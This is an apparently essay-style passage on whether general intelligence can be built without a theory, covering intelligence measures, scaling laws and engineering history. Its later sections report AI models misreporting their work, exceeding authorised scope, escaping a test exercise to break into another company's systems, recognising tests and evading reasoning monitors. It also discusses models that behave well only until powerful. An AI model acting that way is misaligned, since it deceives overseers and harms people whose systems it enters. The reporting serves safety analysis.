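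*Universal Intelligence* also relies on an appeal to Occam's razor that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects. Legg and Hutter defend it by imagining a stranger who points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the player a note until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots the player. Legg and Hutter say "yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. That is a good reason to judge an agent by what it could have expected, but it doesn't show that its performance in the simplest environments should dominate its score. An engineer may care about hospitals and building sites, which have no short descriptions.

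AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so the theory supplies a limit that no design can beat. But an engineer can't use the theory to work out how far a particular machine falls short or which change would improve it, whereas the formula for the rotor requires only a calculator.

### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

In 2006 Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no simple program a computer could run is nearly as good as Solomonoff's method. He considered programs that see the first $n$ bits of a sequence and guess the next, and allowed them unlimited time and data. A program counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

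For any predictor $p$, it is easy to construct a sequence that defeats it. Ask $p$ for its guess and write down the opposite:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n)$$

The predictor is wrong every time. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of $p$ and a few instructions to reverse its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits' complexity must itself contain about a million bits.

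Legg also proved that beyond a certain complexity, no fixed set of mathematical axioms is enough to prove that any particular program has this power. He put that threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. He concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, which supports Goertzel's view of the field.

The theorem is less discouraging in practice, because the sequences it relies on take an enormous amount of computation to generate. Legg showed that one short program can learn any sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. For the hundredth bit that allows about $10^{30}$ steps, and real-world data presumably need fewer. But the program tries every program of up to $n$ bits, so it would take far too long to be useful. Legg adds that his argument also works if complexity includes computing time, so a fast predictor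 always fails on some sequence that takes little longer to generate than the predictor takes to run.

Legg's result also concerns the length of the program, not the length of a theory about it. An airliner has millions of parts, but a short formula describes its lift. Likewise, the program that trains an LLM is short compared with the finished model, which gets most of its complexity from trillions of words of text. There could be a simple theory of how systems learn from such data, even though no simple system can predict everything.

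### Efficiency and limited resources

François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a definition closer to what engineers can test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He thought that skill alone proves little, because a developer can buy it with built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form,

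$$\text{intelligence} \propto \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose that two systems each start with 1,000 bits of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs 1,000 bits of experience and the other needs 9,000. Under a simplified version of Chollet's formula, the first scores five times as high because its knowledge and experience total 2,000 bits, against 10,000 for the second. The full formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. As a practical substitute, Chollet created the ARC tests, which are meant to require only knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as counting and the idea of an object.

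ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because it doesn't count the text a model learned from before the test, which belongs in the denominator of his formula. His definition gives engineers something worth measuring, but they can't use it to predict which design will do well.

Goertzel's own theory starts from the Legg–Hutter measure. In 2010 he replaced its fixed preference for simple environments with weights for the environments and goals that an agent is likely to meet. He also proposed a version that divides success by the computing resources used. In the earlier example, if an agent meets the slide nine times out of ten and the switching game once, the climber's weighted score is $0.9 \times \tfrac13 = 0.30$ and the switcher's is about 0.16. These scores are much more relevant to a machine with a particular job, but the theory doesn't provide the weights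 needed to calculate them.

In 2021 Goertzel brought this work together in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, with a design for a new version of OpenCog. He specifies which processes a mind should contain and how they should share knowledge. Developers can't yet use the theory to predict how well a system with those processes will perform, which is consistent with his claim that the field has no mature theory.

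Pei Wang thinks the decisive condition is scarcity. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, which makes AIXI, with its unlimited computing, nearly the opposite of what he means. His system NARS records how much evidence it has for each belief. If $w$ is the number of relevant observations and $w^+$ the number that support the belief, then

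$$\text{frequency} = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

If a system has seen ten swans, nine of them white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. After 100 swans in the same proportion, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.99. The rules for calculating these values are exact for individual beliefs, but they don't yet let anyone forecast what a whole system will be able to do.

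Wang and colleagues doubt that Marr's scheme can produce such a forecast. Marr started from a fixed problem and looked for a procedure to solve it. They object that people rarely deal with the same problem in the same way twice, because their experience and circumstances have changed. Legg and Hutter's definition allows for this, since their agent's choice may depend on its whole history, but a definition broad enough to cover any possible history gives a designer very little guidance.

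### Scaling laws as tables of lift

Engineers who build LLMs mostly use measurements instead of a theory of intelligence. The Wrights' tables recorded how much lift various wings produced, without explaining why. Scaling laws similarly record how a model's error in predicting text falls as the model gets larger and trains on more data.

The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

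$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the average error per token, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69, $A$ at 406.4, $B$ at 410.7, $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

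$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94$$

An error of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training either model takes a similar amount of computation, but the formula predicts a higher error for Gopher, 1.99. DeepMind built the smaller model, called Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests. This was a real prediction, because the formula had been fitted before Chinchilla was built, using models with at most 16 billion weights.

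It also corrected an expensive mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times as much computation to make their models 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. For two years developers built models that were too large for their data, much as the Wrights built gliders with too little lift because they trusted Smeaton's coefficient. Researchers later traced much of the disagreement to details of the Kaplan team's experiments, such as which weights they counted.

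The Chinchilla figures needed correcting too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from a graph in the paper, refitted the formula, and found that the published estimates matched the data badly. The claimed precision would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500.

| | 2022 estimates | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
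| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited size and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The correction hardly changes the forecasts for models of known size, but it matters a lot for extrapolation. Scaling could reduce Chinchilla's error by another 0.25 according to the original figures, but by only 0.16 according to the corrected ones. The lower limit, $E$, is therefore much less secure than the limit on a hovering rotor, which follows from the laws of motion. $E$ is a number fitted to one type of network and one collection of text.

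Marcus objects to treating scaling laws as laws. In an October 2025 talk quoted by R&D World, he called them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and added that Moore's Law ran out. He is right that they are empirical, and nobody should extend them indefinitely. But the Wrights' tables were also empirical, and they were good enough to design an aeroplane. Marcus cited the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as evidence that scaling was failing. That is weak evidence against the formula, which predicts a model's error on text, not customers' reactions to it.

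This is also the formula's main limitation. A developer wants to know whether a model will be able to write a legal contract, and can't tell that from an average error of 1.94. Small improvements in error can produce sudden changes in ability. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each right with probability $p$. It completes the task with probability $p^{10}$, which is 0.1 per cent when $p$ is 0.5, 35 per cent when $p$ is 0.9, and 90 per cent when $p$ is 0.99. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because the scoring gives no credit for partial success. This helps explain the jumps, but a developer still needs to know $p$ for the task, and the scaling law doesn't provide it.

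Developers can sometimes forecast abilities by measuring them directly. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but acknowledged that other abilities were harder to predict. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the performance of LLMs during reinforcement learning, and used the early part of a long run to predict its final performance. Each of these forecasts covers one kind of task. The Wrights had the same problem in 1901, when they could not have predicted from a table of lift that their glider would turn the wrong way.

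### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation of such regularities is taking shape. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of moving bodies. They want it to start from first principles, make exact predictions and help engineers train networks with less trial and error. They also want it to specify where it stops applying, but they don't explicitly ask for limits on what any machine could achieve.

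Researchers who study neural networks have a great advantage over those who study brains, because they can record every weight at every moment and rerun any experiment. One of the regularities they have found concerns the step size $\eta$ in the training rule. Imagine a single weight $w$ in a valley where the error is $\tfrac12 h w^2$, so that $h$ measures how sharply the valley curves. One step of training gives

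$$w \leftarrow w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

The weight settles towards the bottom only if $h$ is less than $2/\eta$. In a sharper valley, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.01, the critical sharpness is 200. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there, even though the simple calculation suggests that training should fail. Theorists can now explain why it stays there, and their equations closely match the path of the weights. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has fully explained why it rises.

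Another result has already saved money. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider, so engineers had to search for it again on every large model. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to adjust the starting weights and step sizes so that the best settings stay nearly the same. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights, used its settings on one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. Engineers can use their rule to learn about a large network from a small one, roughly as they use the Reynolds number to learn about a full-size aircraft from a small model in a wind tunnel.

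The mathematics behind this rule treats a network as infinitely wide, much as physicists treat a bottle of gas as containing infinitely many particles. In the version that is easiest to solve, theorists shrink the starting weights in the obvious way as the network widens. Each weight then barely moves during training, and the network forms no new internal features. Shrinking the last layer's weights faster allows the network to learn features but makes the equations harder to solve. Theorists can solve them in some special cases but have no general method.

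They also can't derive the scaling laws. With the exponent $\alpha$ at 0.34, a developer needs nearly eight times as many weights to halve the part of the error that depends on size. No theory can reliably predict that exponent from the training text and the design of the network. Simon and colleagues list this among ten problems they expect researchers to solve within a decade. Solving it would be comparable to Kutta's calculation of the lift that Lilienthal had measured.

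Even then, a developer who wanted AGI could not forecast a network's abilities. Simon and colleagues compare their project, learning mechanics, to physics. They compare the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities and goals to psychology. They consider learning mechanics the furthest from psychology. They also accept that it needs a theory of data, because a network can learn only what is in its examples. Nobody knows how to measure the structure of a language the way engineers measure the density of air.

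It is also unclear how many kinds of machine the theory would cover. It applies to neural networks that learn by small adjustments to their weights, which excludes most of OpenCog and all of Cyc. Some evidence suggests that design matters less among these networks than one might expect. Image generators built on quite different networks produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, and larger models of language and vision represent things in increasingly similar ways, by some measures. If the structure of the data causes these similarities, the same principles might apply to brains, as aerodynamics applies to birds as well as aircraft. But Simon and colleagues describe the extent of the match between brains and artificial networks as controversial.

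## Whether general intelligence can be built before it is understood

Companies are training ever larger AI systems, although nobody has a theory for predicting what the systems will be able to do. Goertzel considers this normal, because he expects practice and theory to grow together. David Deutsch, a physicist who pioneered the theory of quantum computers, thinks this approach can't produce AGI, which he believes first requires an advance in philosophy.

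### Deutsch's argument and Goertzel's reply

Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. In 1985 he argued that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could simulate any physical object in any desired detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do what a brain does. But in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he argued that AI researchers had made no progress towards finding that program. In a shorter version posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

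Programmers normally start from a specification. Someone writing a temperature converter can list the right answers beforehand and check the output against them. According to Deutsch, people differ from everything else in nature because they create new explanations, and nobody can list those beforehand. Suppose a programmer listed acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. A program that printed one of them would have created nothing new, because the programmer had already thought of it.

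Deutsch also denies that a program could get explanations by finding patterns in data. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that theories are "bold conjectures" that evidence can test but not supply, according to the editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). For example, every calendar Deutsch saw for decades gave a year beginning with 19, but he was not surprised when the years began with 20, because he knew how calendars work. He concluded that building AGI requires a theory of how minds create explanations, and compared trying to do so without one to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people make them tall enough.

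Goertzel answered the same year in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed practical obstacles: weak computers, scarce funding, and the difficulty of combining many partial methods so that they helped one another. AI has since improved enormously along with computers and funding, which fits his first two explanations better than Deutsch's. His third looks weaker, because LLMs have advanced considerably without the kind of integration he had in mind.

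Deutsch's point about specifications applies best to programs that people write by hand. The developers of an LLM specify a training procedure, not the answers the model will give to new questions. People can also check answers, such as mathematical proofs, that they could not have produced. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) mentions that one of the company's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

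Deutsch could reply that people chose the problem, and that disproving a conjecture isn't the same as explaining something. Human intelligence is a harder counterexample for him, since it evolved without anyone understanding how minds work. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he doubted that anybody had yet reproduced evolution's creation of knowledge in a computer. Even if he was right about the simulations of that time, training on a much larger scale might succeed.

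### Alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become "alchemy" while accepting a prize at NIPS, the field's leading conference, for a paper written with Ben Recht. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that they understood poorly. Rahimi acknowledged that alchemists had made useful discoveries, such as ways to make dyes and glass. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care and public debate.

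In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and have little reason to study a complicated one until it has a practical use. He added that insisting on theory can hold a field back. Machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though they worked, because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer.

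LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their exchange suggests. LeCun agreed that researchers need to understand their methods better, and was helping to organise a workshop on the theory of deep learning. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, said that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers learn what experienced researchers know by intuition. He also agreed that alchemical methods speed up the work.

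One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, the technique for speeding up training that replaced AlexNet's brain-inspired step. Its inventors believed it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by adding random noise after the normalisation step, which made the inputs unstable again. The networks still trained about as well as they did without the noise. Engineers had used the technique successfully for three years with what was probably the wrong explanation. This supports both LeCun's view that they didn't have to wait for the right one and Rahimi's view that a few simple experiments were overdue.

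### Devices that came before their theory

LeCun's precedents don't favour any particular design. In The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*, an engineer and neuroscientist also uses fire and flight to argue that people can make something work before they understand it. People cooked with fire long before Antoine Lavoisier explained burning. But he thinks a computer can no more think than a flight simulator can take someone from Melbourne to London. He would build artificial brain tissue that reproduces the brain's electrical pulses and fields and, if it works, find out how. His simulator argument assumes that thinking is like flying, and it fails if thinking is more like adding, which a computer actually does.

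The steam engine is LeCun's best example. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and in 1765 James Watt thought of his main improvement, a separate vessel for condensing the steam. Sadi Carnot did not publish the work that began thermodynamics until 1824. It led to a formula for the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work:

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

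$T_h$ is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and $T_c$ the temperature at which it gives off heat, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvins), the limit is about 19 per cent. Watt's engines reached roughly 3 per cent. Later engineers could see from the formula how far their engines fell short of the limit, and that hotter steam would raise it.

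Newcomen and Watt did have some science to work with. Air pressure drove Newcomen's piston down when the steam beneath it condensed, and people had been measuring air pressure since the 1640s. Watt measured the steam a model engine used and found that about three-quarters of it went into reheating the cylinder at every stroke. From 1811, engineers in Cornwall published monthly figures on how much water each mine's engine raised per bushel of coal. The average roughly tripled in about 30 years.

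Trial and error was more dangerous with boilers. The United States Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. Some engineers blamed an explosive gas they thought formed in overheated boilers, until experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in the 1830s ruled it out.

LeCun's other examples only partly show invention preceding theory. Dutch spectacle makers built telescopes by 1608, but within three years Johannes Kepler had published a theory of lenses and used it to design a better telescope. Radio came before information theory, as LeCun says, but after James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had produced them in the 1880s. The computer came before computer science departments but after Turing's 1936 paper. Like the Wrights, these inventors lacked a complete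 theory but had useful parts of one.

### The reactor under the football stand

The first nuclear reactor is a much better case for theory. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started it beneath the stands of a football field in Chicago. The team had stacked up graphite blocks, many of them holding uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each generation has $k$ times as many neutrons as the one before, then after $n$ generations

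$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With its control rods out, Fermi's pile reached a $k$ of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes, which is about a thousandfold in 20 minutes and a billionfold in an hour. The pile had no cooling system or radiation shield, so the team could not simply build it and see what happened.

Fermi had a safe way of finding out how close he was. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and a pile with $k$ below 1 multiplies them by

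$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

A $k$ of 0.9 gives ten times as many neutrons, and 0.99 gives a hundred times as many. As $k$ approaches 1, the reciprocal of the neutron count falls towards zero. The team plotted this reciprocal as the pile grew, extended the line to zero, and worked out that the reaction would sustain itself at about the 56th layer. They stopped building at the 57th. On the day of the test, Fermi had the last rod withdrawn in steps and calculated before each step where the neutron count would level off.

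Fermi needed experiments as well as theory. He could not calculate $k$ for a new batch of graphite, so his group built about 30 smaller piles to measure it. The theory was also incomplete. In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, shut down on its own within hours of starting because the reaction was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons, which nobody had allowed for. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004 fuel channels when the physicists asked for 1,500, and the additional fuel compensated for the xenon.

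### When building first works

The reactor's builders needed theory more than Newcomen did because they could learn less from trial and error. Trial and error is also a poor guide to designing ciphers, because a broken cipher looks the same to its user as a secure one. Polish mathematicians broke an early version of Germany's Enigma machine in 1932, but German forces still trusted the machine in 1945. According to Windows on Theory, cryptography resembled alchemy before the theoretical work of Claude Shannon in the 1940s and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in the 1970s.

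| Invention | A trial | The worst likely failure | How builders could tell they were improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Changing one engine | A burst boiler | Water raised per bushel of coal |
| Aeroplane | A glide down a sandhill | The pilot's death | Lift, distance and time in the air |
| First reactor | One more layer of graphite | A runaway reaction in a city | The neutron count, read with the help of theory |
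| Cipher | Sending messages | An enemy reads them all for years | No reliable sign |

Builders can manage with little theory if trials take little time and money, everyone can survive the failures, and progress can be measured. Theory matters most when one of these conditions is missing. Fermi used theory to avoid a trial that would have been too dangerous, and cryptographers use it because they can't tell from experience that a cipher has failed.

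AI developers meet these conditions only partly. Small training runs are cheap, and the error in predicting text shows within minutes whether a change has helped. Full-sized runs are expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Developers can also tell little from the error about what the finished model will do, so they discover most of its abilities and faults by testing it.

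Tests can miss some faults. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model designed to work alone for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. When the model met a restriction, it often looked for a way round it, whereas earlier models had given up. A sequence of actions could be unacceptable even when each step looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can stop it. When the company replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged what they missed to be minor.

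A model can also do damage outside the laboratory before its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post from August 2026, acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. Earlier that summer, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

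### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra. The model did not always report its actions accurately, and it went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at seeing difficult tasks through. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope.

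A supporter of building first can fairly call this a success, because testing revealed the faults before the public had the model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Altman treated the decision as normal business. But OpenAI had not predicted the result, and it still had to investigate the cause when it announced the decision. The Wrights were in a similar position when their 1901 glider turned the wrong way. They understood the problem within about a year, and later pilots benefited.

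OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after a pause that followed a separate incident, and had cut off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, so some of the earlier trouble with honest reporting had evidently persisted. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

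### Aiming a rocket

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that people may build a powerful AI without understanding it, but argued in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) that they could not aim it. The essay is a dialogue set in a world where engineers are building ever more powerful rockets but nobody has discovered calculus or the laws of motion in space. One character assumes a pilot can point the rocket at the Moon and steer. The other wants to work out first how fast a cannonball would have to travel to circle the Earth forever. Nobody plans to fire such a cannonball, but someone who can't solve that simple case doesn't understand enough to reach the Moon.

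A short calculation shows why pointing fails. The Moon moves at about 1.02 kilometres a second, so in a three-day flight it covers

$$1.02 \times 3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 264{,}000 \text{ km}$$

or 76 times its own diameter. More thrust would shorten the journey, but it would not tell anyone where to point. Yudkowsky thinks that AI developers have plenty of thrust and no equivalent of celestial mechanics, so they can't direct a very capable system towards a goal they have chosen.

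Engineers needed trials as well as theory to reach the Moon. In January 1959 the Soviet Luna 1 missed it by about 6,000 kilometres because its rocket engine fired for too long. None of the first six American Ranger probes completed its mission. The seventh sent back close-up pictures in 1964, having corrected its course on the way after tracking stations on Earth measured its position. A slightly wrong theory can be good enough when engineers can measure the error and correct it in time.

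Yudkowsky replies that AI developers won't get seven attempts. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that they must succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone if it has the wrong goals. The main disagreement is over whether there will be such a moment. If abilities grow gradually and weaker models have similar faults to stronger ones, developers can find and fix those faults as Ranger's engineers did. But if a model behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to, earlier tests will mislead developers.

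OpenAI takes the first view and argues for releasing models in stages. No set of tests can reveal every behaviour in advance, so it wants to give a few people access, watch closely, and pause when something goes wrong, much like the process that made aviation safe.

### What learning by trial cost in aviation

Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge of the US Army was the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. He was Orville Wright's passenger on 17 September 1908 when a propeller cracked and cut a wire that braced the tail. Counts of later deaths differ, but around 30 people died in aeroplanes in 1910 and more than twice as many in 1911. In 1929, the worst year for American commercial flying, 51 fatal crashes killed 61 people, about one for every million miles flown. Airlines around the world made about 40 million flights in 2024, and the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal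 accidents.

Pilots sometimes learned from a near miss how to do something that was only explained later. A stalled aeroplane can fall into a spin, and few early pilots recovered from one. In August 1912 Wilfred Parke, a British naval officer, got out of a spin close to the ground by turning the rudder against it, and described to witnesses how he had done it. In 1917 the physicist Frederick Lindemann worked out why aeroplanes spin, and flew into spins himself to take measurements. Instructors could then teach recovery as a routine exercise.

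Early aviation had advantages that AI lacks. Most victims of early crashes had chosen to fly. A crash destroyed one aeroplane and did not make others more likely to crash, whereas a faulty AI model may run as many identical copies, all with the same fault. Investigators could also work out from the wreckage how an aeroplane had broken, but an AI model's behaviour may hide the cause of its failure.

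Even so, tests misled aircraft makers who lacked the right theory. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months, killing 56 people. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal of their cabins after 1,290 and 900 flights. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin, which lasted about 18,000 cycles of pressurisation. But the engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure to prove its strength. They didn't realise that this had stretched the metal at the weakest points and made the section more resistant to cracking than the cabins of the aeroplanes they sold. When government investigators repeatedly pressurised a whole Comet in a water tank, the cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

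If an AI recognises that it is being tested, the behaviour developers observe may differ from the behaviour users will see. A better theory of how models form their goals would help developers decide which tests to trust. Methods for reading a model's internal workings would also help, even without a general theory of intelligence.

### Arguing for safety before a run

Tests have another limit, which is arithmetical. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each task. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, and this drops to 5 per cent when

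$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To be reasonably sure that a serious fault occurs less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without one, a number that computers can run. But regulators require an airliner's designers to show that a catastrophic system failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Designers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation depends on knowing how the parts work and that they fail independently. Nobody can yet divide an LLM into parts in this way, and a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first because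 it may make the same mistakes.

Engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, and says the argument should cover a system from development until after its release. On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra appeared, OpenAI proposed something similar for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases a goal, and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

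In late November the company went further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should pass successive thresholds of capability only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which is the error from the scaling laws in another form:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Chinchilla's error of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7. A scaling law can forecast this number before a run begins, so a developer would know roughly when a threshold was coming, somewhat as Fermi knew at which layer his pile would become critical. But Fermi's neutron count directly measured what could go wrong, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers usually calculate it before the further training that shapes how the model behaves. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI hoped to train acceptable models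 from the same base as the one it had shelved, and these would have started with the same perplexity as the shelved model.

OpenAI wants the main condition for passing the first threshold to be that people can monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.
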